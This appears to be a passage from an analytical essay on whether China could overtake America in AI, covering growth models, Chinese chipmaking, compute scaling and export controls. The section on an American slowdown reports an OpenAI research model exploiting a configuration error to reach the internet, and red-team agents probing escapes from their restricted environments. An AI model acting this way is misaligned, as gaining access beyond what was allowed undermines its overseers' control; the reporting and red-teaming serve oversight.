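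Sytsma calls an advantage decisive when these feedbacks keep widening the income gap until the follower can't realistically catch up. He identifies three mechanisms that could do this:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research.
- In a "development flywheel", wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI gets wider use.
- In a "hardware moat", income from AI pays for more chips and data centres, which support better models and wider use.

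A hardware advantage can protect a lead even if ideas spread fairly freely, because the richer country can build hardware faster than its rival. This would probably favour America, which has more chips and whose leading AI companies earn far more from their models.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. According to his summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, with the gap still growing, in 40% to 60% of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment responds. An intelligence explosion played a part in 96% of these cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached this outcome without one, nearly all through the hardware moat. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about ten years with one, though some runs with one took only three.

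The 40% to 60% share isn't a probability, because it depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, which were deliberately very wide, for things nobody can measure yet. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people can control it. It covers income but leaves out military power and any third countries that might help the follower.

The results are more useful for comparing ways a follower could respond to the leader's advantage. Sytsma tested a policy that slows the leader's AI research and limits its ability to expand, starting only after the leader's income was five times the follower's. This prevented a decisive advantage in more than 90% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Weak measures worked better than strong ones if they started earlier.

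The model doesn't include researchers' skill directly, but skill could affect the gap in AI quality. If Chinese researchers built better AI, the same feedbacks could work in China's favour. Sytsma also thinks China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale could give it an economic advantage even without the best models. That advantage would be separate from research skill, and China would still need enough chips to run the AI.

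## What could make a Chinese skill advantage decisive?

If American laboratories keep several times as much compute as Chinese ones, Chinese researchers will need an extraordinary advantage in skill to win the race. They would need a smaller advantage if AI took over research later than expected, somebody found a method that needs little compute, American laboratories slowed down, or America lost part of its compute lead.

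Some of these changes would only shrink the compute gap, so a smaller skill advantage would be enough. Others would make skill more valuable even if the gap stayed the same.

### A later start

China will have to compete mostly with American-designed chips if AIs take over research in 2028, but it may have enough of its own if that happens in the 2030s. In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China might make advanced chips in large numbers by the early 2030s if Washington kept enforcing its export controls loosely. Strict enforcement, extended to the equipment and components that chip factories use, could delay this until the late 2030s. According to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, China itself expected to need about ten years, or until roughly 2035.

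The most immediate obstacle is limited capacity at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that a shortage of manufacturing capacity limits Chinese AI chips more than weak designs do. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*), but it expects the supply of AI chips to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

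The harder problem is lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, which China can't buy. SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print fairly advanced chips if they expose the same layer several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own advanced DUV machines. These could protect SMIC if it lost access to foreign ones, but wouldn't bring it level with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips.

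Chinese EUV is much further off. In 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source producing just over 15 watts. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, which relays reporting by The Korea Herald. A separate state-backed team in Shenzhen finished a prototype of the whole machine in early 2025. It can generate EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip.

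ASML's early machines had light sources of up to 11 watts in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. By 2018, ASML was using 250-watt sources for mass production, as Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports. If Langdao matched that pace, it would have a usable source in about 2032. It could go faster because it knows that the technology works. But it appears to measure its light before the mirrors collect it, which makes the result look better than it is, and a light source is only one part of the machine.

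| Forecast or target | Date |
|---|---|
| Huawei's founder: China supplies more than 70% of its own needs across the chip industry (CSIS) | 2028 |
| Beijing's target for making chips with Chinese EUV machines (ANI) | 2028 |
| The same goal, according to people familiar with the project (ANI) | 2030 |
| Home-made advanced chips in large numbers, with loose controls (AI Futures Project) | early 2030s |
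| The same, with strict controls (AI Futures Project) | late 2030s |
| A commercially viable Chinese EUV machine, according to outside experts (ANI) | probably not before the late 2030s |

According to CSIS, the 70% target comes from a February 2025 meeting between Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and Xi Jinping. China could meet it without making frontier chips, because most of the industry produces simpler ones. Soha cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese suppliers will take 52% of the country's market for chipmaking equipment by 2028, up from 28% in 2026. That could also happen without China making frontier chips.

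The Chinese manufacturer CXMT began mass production on a new memory platform in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). But the two products it announced are low-power chips of the kind used in phones, so they don't fill the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that holds back Huawei's AI chips.

Huawei plans a new generation of AI chips each year until 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But the world's stock of AI compute has been tripling each year. To keep its share of new compute at that rate, Huawei would also have to make 50% more chips every year. Forecasts of its 2027 output range from 2% to 4% of Nvidia's. The higher figure is from Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, and the lower is from an analysis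 cited by Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

Electricity could favour China sooner. The AI Futures Project expected America to find enough power for 2027 and 2028 but thought energy would help China in the 2030s. It gave no figures, but by a rough calculation, the world's 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents would draw 40 to 50 gigawatts if they were all as efficient as OpenAI's. If the stock tripled every year until late 2029 with no gain in efficiency, it would need more than 1,000 gigawatts, close to the capacity of all American power stations today. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the real figure would be lower. Still, at this pace electricity would probably run short before long, and the country that builds power stations fastest would then have an advantage, provided it had the chips to use them.

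The news from 2026 gives little reason to move the 2025 forecast earlier. China may well make many more AI chips by the early 2030s, but those chips will probably be some way behind the frontier.

Relying on a later start is risky because AIs are already taking over research. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder is mid-2028, the same year Beijing hopes to make its first chips with a Chinese EUV machine. If he is even roughly right, Chinese chips will come too late.

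A later start to the race would mainly shrink the compute gap, but it would also make skill matter somewhat more. People would direct research for longer, and China's many students would have time to become senior researchers. They would also gain experience with bigger clusters, which few of them have worked on today.

### A method that needs less compute

Compute might also become less important because extra compute stops buying much extra ability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen to language models of the present kind. They start from an equation for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

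L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Everything above the floor is avoidable error, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every model with a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by about 3.9 each year. The leader pulls ahead at first but soon has little error left to remove, while the small developer's model keeps improving through these shared advances. With these values, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

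China's position is much better than the small developer's. If China always had a fifth of America's compute and both countries' effective compute grew 14-fold a year, the rate the paper gives the leader, China's avoidable error would always be 28% higher than America's. Both errors would fall by about a third each year, and so would the difference between them. The models would therefore become more alike, but China would still reach each level of error about seven months after America.

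A seven-month lag matches Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. The match is partly luck, because the real compute gap is probably larger than fivefold and China also learns from American models.

Results from 2026 support the argument only on tests where models score close to the maximum. Chinese models matched American ones on competition mathematics but did much worse on CAISI's unpublished programming test and on a long simulated cyberattack. Distillation could also have helped Chinese models catch up on the public tests, so even the matching scores don't show that compute has stopped mattering.

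The paper predicts that leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, they look almost equal on a single step, but over 32 steps the first succeeds 72% of the time and the second 38%. AI research also takes many steps, so a small difference in reliability could matter a good deal.

The paper's evidence is mixed. The best models that need little compute to run had been catching up with the best models overall, but the data on training were inconclusive and, if anything, suggested a steady or growing gap. Gundlach and colleagues also limit their claim to models that learn from a fixed body of human text. Laboratories increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and a model can go on learning this way after it has matched human writing. Gundlach and colleagues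 add that a small difference in ability can decide a contest against an opponent, so a developer with more compute might keep pulling ahead.

An entirely new method could need far less compute than current ones. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as CSIS points out, so there is plenty of room for improvement. If research needed only small experiments, a shortage of chips would no longer hold back a large or talented staff. That would increase the value of skill more than any other change considered here.

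It would also undermine the American strategy. Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI plan, describes the American economy in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* as "a highly leveraged bet on deep learning", with compute as the most important input. He thinks China is concentrating on following closely, putting AI to use and building robots. Ball considers America's bet a good one and sees few reasons to expect deep learning to stop working.

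The main objection is that a Chinese inventor would probably not be the only one with the method for long. American companies soon adapted the techniques that DeepSeek published. A Chinese laboratory could keep a discovery secret, but if the method needs few chips, rivals can also test it with few chips once they have a hint of how it works.

Once a Chinese method leaked, America could use it on more chips, and would gain even more if the method worked better at larger scale, as the Transformer did. China would benefit most from a method that soon stops improving with more compute, because America's extra chips would then do little to improve a model, though they could still run more copies of it.

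### An American slowdown

American laboratories stopped some of their work in 2026. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

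Eleven days is about 5% of a seven-month lag. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down enough to gain "an extra year or two". If American laboratories worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress, about equal to China's present lag. If they stopped completely for a year and China kept up its own pace, China would have more than enough time to draw level.

Chinese laboratories might not keep up that pace, because they make some of their progress by learning from American models. As they got closer, they would have less to copy and would have to discover more for themselves. A long American slowdown would therefore make original research more valuable as well as shrink the lag. It wouldn't remove the compute gap, because American companies could keep installing chips while they held back training, then resume with a larger stock.

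Short pauses would matter more once AIs were doing most of the research. In the earlier example where research and leaks both run ten times faster, China's lag is about two weeks, so an 11-day pause would remove most of it.

Safety rules would reduce America's lead much less than a pause would. Alexander estimated in November 2025 that the tests in the main American bills might cost a company $25 million, while training OpenAI's next big model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. He estimated that America's tenfold advantage in training would fall to about 9.8-fold.

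Alexander's estimate is rough and predates the 2026 pauses. OpenAI's 11-day pause alone took up 3% of the year, more than he allowed for all the rules together. But OpenAI stopped because its own safeguards had failed, not because a law required it, so the pause isn't evidence that he underestimated the delay from regulation.

Safety work can also help America keep its lead. As Alexander points out, the measures that stop an AI from breaking out of a data centre make it harder for spies to break in. Chips that report their location are also harder to smuggle. OpenAI's red-team agents found ways to move between the company's systems and reach the open internet, and a skilled attacker might have used the same flaws to steal research. A pause of a week or two would leave America further ahead if it prevented the theft of a model that took months to build.

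An American slowdown would help China most if China didn't slow down too. Most advocates of a long pause want a treaty that also binds China, and a pause in both countries would leave the compute gap roughly unchanged.

### Losing Taiwan, or selling the chips

The AI Futures Project wrote in a 2025 post that almost all advanced chips came from Taiwan. A Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off that supply, and a commenter on the post thought the outcome would then be unpredictable.

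The immediate effect would be smaller than that suggests, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Suppose American compute stayed at seven times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese factories added one million in the first year and then doubled their output every year, China would need almost five years to catch up. The first-year figure of one million is illustrative, though it is in line with Huawei's small share of world production.

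China would suffer from the disruption too. It relies on American-designed chips for most of its compute, and TSMC makes those as well. The AI Futures Project noted that Huawei's best chips had used silicon made by TSMC, and that one of Huawei's newest systems also used South Korean memory. If Chinese factories had to replace both, their chips would probably be worse and more expensive.

A war over Taiwan would make skilled researchers more valuable in both countries. American laboratories have been multiplying their compute every year, and without new chips they would have to rely on better software for nearly all their progress. But American researchers would still have several times as many chips to run experiments on as Chinese researchers, so China would need much better researchers, or far more of them, to get ahead.

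Looser export controls could shrink the gap faster and without a war. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress's calculations of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual level. If Washington had approved the advanced chip sales under discussion in late 2025, America would have added only about twice as much. In one of the institute's scenarios, China adds more than America. These ratios cover only new chips, so the gap in total compute would have closed more slowly.

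American policy has recently moved the other way. The Trump administration resisted tighter rules on foreign access to American AI technology until a scandal at Nvidia, then restricted remote access to chips in November, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Miller says that without the restriction, rented compute might have grown from a fifth of what Chinese technology companies use to a third in 2027. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia has since announced its own limits on exports and will require some overseas data centres to verify where their chips are.

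In prepared remarks to Congress on 1 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected that tight controls give Huawei a protected home market in which to develop rival products, according to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. Nvidia would profit from more exports, but Chinese companies that can't get American chips do have a stronger reason to buy Huawei's. Alexander replies that China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells it. Industry observers quoted in China's state-run Global Times also say that the move to domestic chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, selling more chips would help Chinese laboratories now but do little to hold Huawei back later.

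Looser export controls would narrow the compute gap that Chinese researchers have to make up for, but wouldn't make those researchers any better or more valuable relative to a chip. If America had twice China's compute, China could roughly match America's pace in software with a staff two to four times as large. Washington could bring China a good deal closer to that twofold gap by approving more chip sales.
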